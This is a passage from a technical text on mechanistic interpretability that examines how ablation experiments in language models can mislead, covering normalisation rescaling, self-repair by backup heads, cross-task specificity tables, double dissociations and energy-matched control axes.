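Ablating many components, or a wide subspace, removes many small contributions at once. Different contributions matter to different tasks, so performance may fall on every task even if no single part is a hub. In that case, the damage should grow gradually with the number of parts removed, and ablating a random set of the same size, like the one in Li and Subramani's measure of necessity, should cause about as much damage.

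In the Gemma experiment, removing the 50 features that responded most to repeated text lowered copying accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, while removing 50 random features lowered it by less than 1, so lost capacity explains little of the drop. It explains even less when a very small ablation does severe damage. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, 2026) reports that masking 3 to 10 neurons, about a hundred-millionth of the parameters, is enough to destroy a model's language ability.

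### Rescaling by normalisation

Normalisation can spread the effects of an ablation to parts of the stream that the researcher never touched. Most current models use RMS normalisation, which Sun and colleagues write, for a stream vector h with d entries, as

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Every block receives this normalised vector, not h itself. The result always has length √d, so if one part of h gets smaller, everything else must get larger.

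Suppose a researcher removes the component along an axis that holds 80% of the stream vector's squared length. The squared length falls to 20% of its original value, so the length falls to √0.2, or about 0.447, of its original value. The next normalisation divides by this smaller length, which makes everything that remains 1/0.447, or about 2.24, times as large as it would have been without the removal.

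In the earlier example of removing a direction, the vector (2, 1) lost 80% of its squared length and became (0.8, −0.6). Normalisation would have scaled this remainder to about (0.51, −0.38) before the ablation, but scales it to about (1.13, −0.85) afterwards.

In general, removing a share f of the squared length multiplies the rest by 1/√(1 − f):

| Share of squared length removed | Everything else multiplied by |
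|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.41 |
| 80% | 2.24 |
| 99% | 10 |

Attention is especially sensitive to this rescaling. Each attention score is a product of two vectors, one computed at the current position and one at the position it might attend to. If the ablation removes 80% of the squared length at both positions, normalization scales up what remains at each by 2.24, so the part of the score that comes from the untouched directions grows by a factor of 2.24 × 2.24, or 5. When the head turns its scores into weights, a mild preference for one token can become an almost exclusive one. This can happen on any task, even one that doesn't use the removed axis.

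Zeroing massive activations is an extreme case. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507. If the other 4,094 entries were typically about 0.5 in size, removing those two would make the others about 93 times larger after the next normalisation. This rescaling, as well as the loss of the attention sink, may therefore contribute to the collapse.

Normalisation can hide damage as well as cause it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, consider a head whose output affects the answer only by adding directly to the final stream. If S is the number that the last normalisation divides by and S′ is its value after the ablation, then

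change in the right answer's logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so shortening the stream by 2% offsets more than a third of the 0.5 lost by removing the head. The wrong answers' logits grow by the same factor, which makes the model more confident but does not restore the information the head supplied about the prompt. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 for about 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

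A researcher can test for this cause by repeating the ablation with each normalisation's divisor held at its value from the intact run. If performance on the control tasks recovers, the damage came from rescaling. The researcher can also remove a different axis that holds as much of the squared length, although the effect of removing an axis also depends on how much the position along it varies between prompts.

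### Self-repair

All the causes so far make a component look more widely important than it may be. Self-repair has the opposite effect, because later parts of the model make up for the missing component and the damage shrinks or disappears.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers can compensate for an ablated one. They ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual sentences. In one example, ablating layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Later MLP blocks, which normally suppress the most likely token, also suppressed it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

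Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They found it in models of several families and sizes. It usually restored only part of a head's contribution, sometimes restored more than the head had supplied, and varied greatly from token to token. Normalisation accounted for perhaps 30% of the self-repair.

Self-repair can make an important part of a circuit look dispensable. GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the right name to the output in the task about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's 2.57-logit lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

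Researchers disagree about what these backups do before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation comes from counterweights, parts that already oppose a signal in the intact model and oppose it less when the signal weakens. They found that a part's contribution changed almost linearly as the signal weakened, whereas the contribution of a part that switched on only once the signal was lost should stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contribution at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of its range. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights.

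In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task also showed a linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that some supposed backups are active all along. Dormant backups could still exist elsewhere, since the main experiments used a single true-or-false task. Whether the backups are active or dormant, a simple ablation understates how much the model was using the component.

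Gupta and colleagues measured how much self-repair hides. They removed heads that contribute to the right name in six sizes of the Pythia model, choosing the ablations so that the lost contribution was roughly equal. They then repeated the ablation while holding the heads that normally compensate at their outputs from the intact run. The figures are in logits, and a negative number means that the right name's lead grew:

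| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead, later heads free to respond | Fall in the lead, compensating heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ablating the heads reveals almost the whole loss if the compensating heads are held fixed, but an ordinary ablation would suggest that the heads do not matter at all. The larger models repaired less on this task, partly because their heads suppressed the right name less to begin with, so there was less suppression to remove. An ablation that does no damage in a small model may therefore do a lot of damage in a larger one.

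Holding heads at their old outputs can itself do damage. When the researchers did this in the 2.8B model, the lead fell by twice the contribution they had removed, possibly because the held outputs no longer matched the rest of the residual stream.

A control task can be unaffected by an ablation and still depend on the ablated component. If ablating a component damages arithmetic but not translation, the model might not use the component for translation, or it might use it but have a better backup than it has for arithmetic. A hub would therefore look just like a specialised mechanism if the model could compensate for its loss on every task but one.

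A researcher can tell these apart by repeating the ablation on the translation prompts while holding the later heads at their normal outputs. If performance now drops, that would suggest the model was using the component to translate.

Another test is to look for parts that become important only once the component is gone. Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed each of 16 other sets of three heads, whose loss damaged the task by a similar amount, the 94% fell to about 40%. The backups therefore responded to the loss of the three main heads in particular,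 not to damage in general.

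## Cross-task ablations: comparing damage on the target task and on other tasks

In a cross-task ablation, a researcher identifies a component using one task, ablates it, and measures the damage on that task and on others. Results for several tasks form a table with one row per ablated component and one column per task. Comparing entries along a row and comparing them down a column can lead to opposite conclusions about specificity.

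### Reading the table by row and by column

Results from *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* show how this happens. The model was Gemma 2 2B, which got every question right on three tasks: recalling facts about countries, translating words, and transforming verbs (into the past tense, for instance). For each question, the researchers looked for modules, which are groups of sparse-autoencoder features that become active on the same tokens. They then ablated the modules for one question and tested the model on other questions from all three tasks. These are the average points of accuracy lost:

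| Modules ablated | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Translation | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Verbs | 27 | 36 | 37 |

Ablating the verb modules damages performance on translation almost as much as on verb questions (bottom row), which makes the modules look general. But only ablating the verb modules damages performance on verb questions (last column), which makes them look specific.

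The ablation is the same across a row, so its size cannot explain why performance drops more on one task than on another, but some tasks may be easier to disrupt. Comparing ablations within a column avoids this problem because the task is the same, but some ablations may disrupt the whole model more than others. Ablating the verb modules seems to be unusually disruptive, which would explain both patterns.

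The specificity gap, which Li and Subramani use, is a comparison down a column. If D(c, t) is the accuracy that task t loses when a researcher ablates the circuit for task c, then

specificity gap for t = D(t, t) − mean of D(c, t) over the other tasks' circuits

For verbs this gives 37 − (0 + 0)/2 = 37 points, and for translation 17 − (7 + 36)/2 = −4.5 points. The difference along the row is 37 − (27 + 36)/2 = 5.5 points for verbs and 17 − 0 = 17 for translation, so the two methods disagree about which modules are more specific. Calculating both differences is therefore worthwhile, as is checking the individual entries, because a mean can hide one badly damaged control task. The entries for a module's own task understate its importance because they leave out the question whose modules the researchers removed.

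The way the researchers found these modules also favoured specific ones. They discarded every feature active on more than 1% of ordinary text, including those active almost everywhere, which are good candidates for hubs. When they ablated such features in preliminary experiments, the model's output became incoherent. The fact that other tasks were spared therefore shows that selective modules exist, but gives little indication of how much of the model they make up.

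### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, an ablation damages task A and spares task B. This might happen only because A is easier to disrupt. A double dissociation adds a second ablation that damages B and spares A. If A were simply more fragile, the second ablation should have damaged it too.

The idea of a double dissociation comes from studies of people with brain lesions, and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named it in the 1950s. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise most other objects. Another patient recognised faces normally but had trouble recognising objects and reading. Together, these cases show that neither face recognition nor object recognition can be just an easier version of the other.

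Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations in artificial networks. In one experiment they trained ten small recurrent networks, each updating a vector of 256 numbers at every time step. The networks received noisy evidence about a direction of motion and a colour, plus a signal indicating which one to report. Individual neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour and the signal.

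The researchers then trained a linear map to rewrite the vector as three blocks of numbers, so that a simple readout could produce the motion answer from one block and the colour answer from another. The third block held whatever remained. To ablate a block, they set it to zero at every time step and converted the result back into the original form. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Ablated part | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
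|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

To measure a double dissociation, Saha and colleagues take the smaller of the two intended losses and subtract the larger of the two unintended ones, counting a negative result as zero. Here the intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points. The index is high only if each ablation causes a large loss on its target task and little loss on the other task.

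Because the researchers trained the map to separate the tasks, they checked whether a flexible enough map could separate anything. They tested random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts, and maps trained on shuffled answers. The random maps gave an average index of about 0.1 points and the maps trained on shuffled answers gave 1 point, compared with 26 for the real maps in the same test. The separation must therefore depend on how the networks represent the tasks.

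Ablating the remainder lowered accuracy on each task by about 15 points, as one would expect from a hub. Saha and colleagues conclude that the remainder holds or supports information that the tasks share or that duplicates what is in the other subspaces. But the remainder also contains most of the 256 dimensions, so some of the damage could come from lost capacity. Ablating only the axis that best predicted motion, or only the one that best predicted colour, changed accuracy by less than half a point. An ablation can therefore show no damage on any task because the ablated component is too small.

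### Plaut's objection

A double dissociation does not prove that a network has separate modules. The psychologist David Plaut argued this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using an artificial network that reads words aloud through their meanings. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up connections, which turn a rough pattern of meaning into the pattern for a known word, impaired the reading of concrete words more.

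The network used both sets of connections for every word. Concrete words had more features of meaning for the clean-up connections to use, so the network relied on each set to a different degree for the two kinds of word. In a language model, two shared components could produce a double dissociation in the same way. The pattern rules out the explanation that one task is simply more fragile than the other, but it does not show that either component serves only one task.

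Plaut also pointed out that lesions of the same size and location can have different effects, so two individual lesions may form a double dissociation by chance. Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small suggests how easily this could happen with attention heads. Huang ablated 1,000 random sets of five heads and calculated how much more each ablation damaged the copying of repeated words than it damaged addition. The difference averaged 0.011 nats, but it exceeded 0.163 in 5% of the sets and was below −0.130 in another 5%. Someone who picked one set from each end would have one ablation that damaged copying more and another that damaged addition more, even though both sets were random.

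Repeating the measurements on new prompts may not expose the mistake, because the heads may really differ in this way. Comparing the chosen components with the full range of randomly chosen ones is a better safeguard. The heads Huang selected for copying did not stand out from that range.

### Heads and MLP blocks compared with neurons

Li and Subramani measured specificity gaps for circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks, and for circuits of individual MLP neurons. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, the name task about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B.

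They found each circuit in two ways, once with gradients averaged between the corrupted and clean inputs and once with relevance patching. They then zeroed it and measured accuracy on all six tasks. They also ablated random sets matched in size and type, which they need for their measure of necessity. The averages over models and tasks were:

| Parts of the circuit | Attribution method | Necessity | Specificity gap, in points |
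|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Averaged gradients | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Averaged gradients | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 | 26.8 |

With averaged gradients, neuron circuits and circuits of heads and blocks are about equally necessary, but only the neuron circuits are specific to their task. Ablating another task's heads and blocks damages the target task nearly as much as ablating the target task's own.

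The figures for heads and blocks under relevance patching are harder to interpret. Ablating these circuits does little more damage than ablating random ones, which leaves little damage to test for specificity. The average gap of 5.4 points also comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

The contrast between heads and neurons remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their means instead of zeros. The gaps, in the order of the table, were 1.6, 6.9, 36.1 and 30.7 points.

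#### Overlap and circuit size

The circuits made of heads and blocks lack specificity largely because they contain the same parts. Li and Subramani measure this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With averaged gradients, the overlap between any two tasks in the Gemma models was between 0.62 and 1. The circuits for true-or-false expressions and for the name task were identical, so ablating one did the same damage as ablating the other. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19 in any model, except those for the two sets of science questions, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

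Some of the overlap follows from the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components on an addition prompt includes 23.7 of them on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% includes all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads. Removing nearly every MLP block would ruin performance on almost any task, so it is not surprising that these circuits fail the test.

Smaller circuits are somewhat more specific. With the top 5% of components, most gaps are still close to zero, except on the name task in the Gemma models. With the top 1%, the addition circuit is specific in most models. The experiment is good evidence that the larger circuits are unspecific, but weaker evidence that no small group of heads and blocks could be specific.

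#### The parts that only one task uses

A circuit could include both general components and a few specialised ones. To look for the specialised ones, Li and Subramani sorted the components of each pair of circuits into those in both circuits, those only in the target task's circuit, and those only in the other task's circuit, then ablated each group separately. For this test they included only components that ranked in the top 10% on every prompt.

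On every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components found only in the target task's circuit did about as much damage to the other tasks as to the target task, or more. On the name task, the colour questions and the true-or-false expressions, these components were not very necessary even for the target task. Li and Subramani suggest that the attribution method may have selected them by mistake, or that they may contribute to the task without being able to support it alone. Self-repair could also make them look less necessary than they are.

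For addition, by contrast, removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on that task and an average of 25% on the other tasks. Whole heads and blocks can therefore be fairly selective, even when the complete circuit is not. A 25% loss is still substantial, so these components do not fit the strict definition of a specialised mechanism.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which the researchers did not analyse further, and three were attention heads. One head put 76% of its attention from the last position in the prompt on the marker that opens the text, so it is an attention sink. Another put 74% on the body of the prompt, often on the tokens that mattered most, with 34% going to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the name task. The third divided its attention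 almost equally between the opening marker and the body.

These attention patterns suggest that the three heads do general-purpose work. The researchers ablated whole circuits, so their results do not show how ablating any one of these heads would affect the six tasks. Other researchers have taken shared heads as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm, but that explanation is less obvious when the tasks are addition and school science.

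#### Specific neurons that change from prompt to prompt

Neuron circuits pass the specificity test but leave out most of the neurons that matter on any one prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% on each prompt is about 24,000 neurons. On average, only about 2,240 of these (9.4%) rank that high on at least half of a task's prompts, compared with 91% to 100% for heads and blocks. The neuron circuit therefore contains only the neurons that a task's prompts have in common, and on some tasks these are not enough to identify the parts that determine the answer.

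The clearest example is the name task, where ablating the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy at all, so the specificity gap is zero for lack of damage. Li and Subramani found the same with circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features that mattered on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. When they instead ablated each prompt's own most important features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.

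On average, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits. The gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and blocks. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. They were also slightly more consistent, mainly because of addition.

One would expect this difference between blocks and neurons if each block contains unrelated features. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons.

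### Forty-six tasks in four domains

A much larger experiment suggests that neurons specialise by broad type of task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They divided the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, because each domain relies on a different network in the human brain.

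Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers used gradients to find the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons. They measured accuracy on every other task while replacing those neurons' activations with their values from the other prompt in the pair. The 46 tasks gave 46 × 45 = 2,070 combinations.

Ablating neurons found on one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The difference appeared in all four domains:

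| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues found that ablating a domain's neurons damaged its own tasks more than other tasks, and that its tasks were damaged more by ablating its own neurons than by ablating those from other domains. This makes it unlikely that the pattern arose because some tasks were fragile or some ablations unusually disruptive. Average accuracy before the ablations was also similar across domains, between 81% and 85%.

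Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to the subject of a prompt rather than help with the reasoning. The researchers tested this with GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of words but could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the important neurons for language differed from those for the other tasks, but those for the three kinds of reasoning did not form separate groups. This supports their view that the finer divisions in the other models reflect reasoning. But GPT-2 is far smaller than those models and probably represents meaning less precisely, so the comparison is not decisive. The researchers also report that similarity between prompts does not fully account for the overlap between neurons.

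More seriously, the selection method would miss some hubs. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts in a pair gets an estimated importance of zero, even if every task needs it. The method would have missed the constant gain in the toy network for this reason. Han and colleagues obtained similar results with zero and mean ablation, but only on neurons they had already selected this way. The experiment therefore shows that neurons that help to distinguish one answer from another are mostly specific to a domain, but it doesn't show how many neurons are needed by every domain. The same limitation applies to the neuron circuits in the six-task experiment.

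### Control tasks that cannot reveal damage

An ablation can seem to leave a control task unharmed only because accuracy on that task is already too low to fall further, as with Huang's addition problems. On copying, the target task, accuracy was instead close to its maximum. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the prompts right, although the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Zeroing one of the selected heads reduced this probability to about 29% on average. The right word can still be the model's first choice after a fall of that size, in which case accuracy does not change.

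A ceiling on the target task can therefore hide the damage to it. An ablation can also create a floor by reducing performance on every task to chance. The specificity gap is then close to zero, even if a smaller ablation would have been selective.

In the six-task experiment, accuracy on the true-or-false expressions had little room to fall, because the intact Gemma 2 2B Instruct got only 57% right, 7 points above chance. Including such a task brings the average specificity gap closer to zero, but this effect cannot explain the contrast between heads and neurons, because Li and Subramani used the same tasks for both.

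Log-probability avoids floors and ceilings, but equal changes can still mean different things on different tasks. The average log-probability on Huang's addition problems was −7.44 nats, or a probability of about 0.06%. Ablating the selected heads lowered this by 0.27 nats on average, to a probability of about 0.045%. The model fails both before and after the ablation. It is unclear what we can learn about the model's arithmetic from such a change, since the model may not have been doing any. A better control task is one that the model can do, but not so easily that moderate damage leaves its performance unchanged.

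Two tasks can also differ in fragility even when the model does both well. Li and Subramani found an example in OLMo-2-1B near the end of its training, when it got 93 to 98% of the colour questions right. Ablating a large circuit for the task reduced accuracy to between 28 and 30%, but ablating the same number of random components also reduced it, to between 38 and 63%. Much of the drop therefore came from how many components were removed rather than which ones. Random ablations on every task, including the controls, would show how much of each loss to expect from fragility alone.

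### Control tasks that share the computation

If a control task uses the same computation as the target task, even a perfectly specialised mechanism will fail the test. Saha and colleagues show this with networks trained on 11 tasks. One task was to report the stronger of two stimuli, and another added a delay between them. The researchers tried many ways of dividing the networks' activity, but the double dissociation index for this pair never exceeded 5.2 points. For a pair of unrelated tasks, it reached 70.4 points in one type of network and 47.2 in another.

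In the 46-task experiment, neurons found using one arithmetic task would probably have looked general if the only controls had been other formal tasks. They may serve formal reasoning as a whole without being specific to arithmetic.

A shared answer format can cause the same problem even when the tasks cover different subjects. Three of the six tasks in Li and Subramani's experiment were multiple-choice, so a component that selects the letter of the answer could matter to all three. If a researcher had described that component as a mechanism for answering science questions, it would look unspecific because the description was wrong.

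A useful set of controls therefore includes some tasks that are similar to the target and some that are less so. For a component that supposedly adds numbers, these might be subtraction, copying numbers, multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, and translation. If ablation damages subtraction but not copying, the component may do arithmetic more generally. If it damages copying as much as addition, the component may represent numbers rather than add them. Damage to translation would be evidence for a hub, provided that the ablation had not disrupted the model in some other way.

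### Code that ablates the wrong component

Even well-chosen controls are useless if the code does not remove the component named in the table. Huang found this fault in code for zeroing single heads in GPT-2. A cross-task table made with this code would attribute damage to the wrong components, so it could show broad damage for a specialised head or narrow damage for a hub. The faulty and correct methods differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the average effect of correctly ablating a random head. The error was just as serious in DistilGPT2, where the effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.001.

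Huang proposes testing the ablation code before running the experiment. One test checks that the code zeroes the chosen head's output before the block mixes the heads, and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged. Another checks that switching off the ablation restores the model's original output. The faulty code would pass the second test but fail the first.

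## Control axes: comparing a direction with other directions of equal weight

A cross-task ablation removes the same component on different tasks. When the component is a direction, a researcher can also compare it with other directions, called control axes, by removing each of them on the same task. Suppose that removing one direction lowers accuracy on arithmetic by 20 points. If removing the control axes does the same, there is no reason to link the first direction to arithmetic in particular.

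A study that uses control tasks still needs control axes. If arithmetic is more fragile than the control task, removing almost any direction will seem to damage arithmetic selectively. To detect this, a researcher can measure performance on both tasks after removing each control axis, then check whether the difference in damage between the tasks is unusually large for the tested direction.

The comparison depends heavily on which control directions the researcher picks. Some directions account for a large part of the residual-stream vector, but researchers usually draw a direction at random, which accounts for almost none of it.

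### How little a random axis removes

Suppose a model's stream vectors have 4,096 entries. A vector's squared positions along 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to its squared length. A random axis is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average it holds 1/4,096 of the squared length, or 0.024%. It also holds 1/4,096 of the variance on average, where variance measures how much the vectors differ from one prompt to another. If the tested axis holds 3% of the variance, removing it takes away about 123 times as much variance as removing an average random axis (0.03 × 4,096).

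Drawing more random axes does not close this gap. A vector's position along a random axis roughly follows a normal distribution. An axis with 123 times the average share would be about 11 standard deviations from the mean, and a billion billion draws would probably not produce one. So if the tested direction did damage only because it is large, random axes would still look harmless.

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, rated 636 short sentences on a scale from −5 for despair to 5 for compassion and peace, and fitted a linear probe to predict the rating from a model's vector for the sentence. In five models, the probe's direction accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in the vectors, while random directions accounted for between 0.049% and 0.259% on average. These averages are almost exactly 1/2,048 and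 1/384, and the widest and narrowest models have vectors with 2,048 and 384 entries, so the average share for random directions depends on little besides the model's width.

The probe's direction accounted for about 6 times as much variance as a random direction in the narrowest model, and about 98 times as much in the widest. Most of this increase comes from width, because the probe direction's share of the variance was only three times larger in the widest model.

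*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports a far larger ratio. For each of 17 concepts, such as negation and sentiment, Henry averaged a model's vectors separately for sentences with and without the concept, then took the direction from one average to the other. Removing this direction reduced the separation between the two groups of sentences by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, the median ratio of the first reduction to the second was 2,552.

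This ratio grows in proportion to the model's width, so Henry does not treat it as a measure of the direction's importance. If a random axis removes 1/d of the separation in a model with d dimensions, a direction that removes 66.3% has a ratio of about 2,716 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and about 1,358 in one with 2,048.

The experiment proves that removing an arbitrary axis is not enough to destroy the separation. In all 472 combinations, removing the concept direction reduced the separation more than removing any of ten random directions did, and that comparison does not depend on width. But Henry had left out 21 combinations, mostly from GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation at all. Henry also measured a distance between internal vectors, not a change in the model's answers. The concept direction runs from one group's average to the other's,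 so removing it must bring the averages together at the layer where it is removed. A smaller separation at the final layer shows that later layers do not fully restore it, but not that the model needs it for a task.

### Controls that rule out more

The table ranks five kinds of control axis from the weakest to the strongest test of whether a direction is just one of many whose removal would damage the model. The second column applies when removing the control axis does much less damage than removing the tested direction.

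| Control axis | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Removing any direction does this damage | The tested direction does damage because it is large |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting method finds damaging directions even in noise | The tested direction is larger |
| Direction that failed validation | Any direction fitted to this kind of contrast does this damage | The failed direction is smaller |
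| Energy-matched random direction | Any change of this size does this damage | Later layers ignore most random directions |
| High-variance principal component | Any direction along which the stream varies this much does this damage | The tested direction also serves tasks that nobody measured |

A shuffled-label control is a direction fitted after randomly assigning the labels to the prompts. Zhao used this control with the sentence ratings. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing the real direction lowered R², the share of the variation in ratings that a new probe could predict, from 0.78 to 0.27. Removing a shuffled-label direction left it at 0.78, so the fitting procedure alone does not explain the loss. But the shuffled-label directions held much less variance than the real one, so the comparison does not show whether the loss came from what the real direction represents or from how much variance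 it holds.

A control axis is energy-matched if removing it reduces the activations' squared length by as much as removing the tested axis does. A random axis holds too little of the squared length for this, so researchers usually subtract a vector longer than the stream's component along that axis. Suppose a stream vector has a squared length of 100, a position of 3 along the tested axis and a position of 0.1 along a random one. Removing the tested axis reduces the squared length to 91. To make a change of the same size, the researcher subtracts 3 along the random axis, which moves the position from 0.1 to −2.9 and increases the squared length to about 108.

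The two changes are equally large, but one shortens the vector and the other lengthens it, so the next normalisation will enlarge the rest of the stream in the first case and shrink it in the second. The control also gives later layers a value along the random axis that they have probably never received. If the control still does no damage, that is fairly strong evidence that size is not the explanation, but if it does, the unfamiliar value may be the cause.

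Principal components allow a closer match. They are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. Suppose the first component p accounts for 20% of the variance and another component q accounts for almost none. An axis between them, cos θ · p + sin θ · q, accounts for about cos²θ × 20%. To match a tested axis that accounts for 3%, the researcher sets cos²θ to 0.15. Repeating this with different choices of q gives a set of control axes that each account for about 3%, and the researcher can remove each one in the ordinary way.

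A high-variance component is also the most plausible hub among the controls, because the stream varies so much along it that later layers have probably learned to use its values. If removing the component ruins performance on every task, while removing a tested direction of similar size ruins performance on only one, size cannot explain the difference. If removing either one ruins performance on every task, the researcher has no grounds for calling the tested direction specialised.

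### Removing an axis to zero or to its mean

Energy matching requires a decision about what counts as energy. The average squared position along an axis is the square of the mean position plus the variance. If positions along an axis average 9 with a standard deviation of 1, the average square is 81 + 1 = 82. Projecting to zero takes away all 82. Projecting to the mean takes away only the 1 that varies:

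h′ = h − ((h − m)·v)v

where m is the average stream vector. A control axis that matches the tested one on variance would be far too small a match for projection to zero.

Zhang and colleagues report an axis's share of the squared length before and after subtracting the mean in two multimodal models. In BAGEL, which both interprets and generates images, one axis held between 47% and 58% of the squared length at layers 21 to 26, but only between 0.43% and 3.16% of what remained after they subtracted the mean. Projecting this axis to zero therefore removes mostly a constant, much like zeroing the shared gain g in the toy network. In Chameleon-7B, the axis they tested held 0.13% of the squared length at layer 5 and 0.14% after they subtracted the mean, so whether to subtract the mean matters less there.

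All their main ablations project towards zero, though in BAGEL they subtract only half of each vector's coordinate along the axis. With half of the vector's squared length on that axis, this still shortens the vector enough that normalisation enlarges its other components by about 26%. The BAGEL ablation was compared with 22 random directions that were not matched for energy, so the comparison does not rule out this rescaling as a cause of the damage.

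### The vision-language axis in Chameleon-7B

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether training on images changes how a model reasons about text. They tested ten models trained on both, using text-only prompts. For each model, they computed a vision-language axis by subtracting the average image vector from the average text vector. Chameleon-7B has one vocabulary for text and image tokens, so for that model they averaged the embeddings of each group of tokens.

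Zhang and colleagues removed the axis after layer 5 and tested the model on 250 prompts for each of two tasks. In the navigation task, the model reads a list of movements and answers whether they lead back to the starting point. Accuracy on this task fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose by 5.6, a difference of 33.2 points. They call this a double dissociation, but it is a single dissociation in the usual sense because they removed only one axis.

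None of 101 random directions produced as large a difference. For a stricter test, the researchers removed the vision-language axis from layers 0 to 7 together and compared it with 20 energy-matched random directions. Removing it produced a difference of 15.2 points. The control axes averaged −1.9 with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none came close to the vision-language axis.

This is good evidence that size does not explain the result. The energy-matched test covers only the block of eight layers, but it would be surprising if size mattered more at layer 5 alone. The axis is so small there that removing it would make normalisation enlarge the rest of an average vector by less than 0.1%.

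#### Why the block gives both 32.0 and 15.2

In another run, removing the same axis from the same eight layers produced a difference of 32.0 points (95% confidence interval 24.8 to 45.4) instead of 15.2 (10.0 to 20.5). The intervals do not overlap, so chance variation between prompts is unlikely to explain the gap.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain this gap, but they explain a similar one. Removing the axis at layer 5 lowered the navigation score by 27.6 points in one session and 13.2 in another, and they attribute the discrepancy to different protocols with slightly different baselines. The block figures probably differ for the same reason. Two further runs of the block ablation, with 150 prompts per task, give differences of 20.0 and 25.4.

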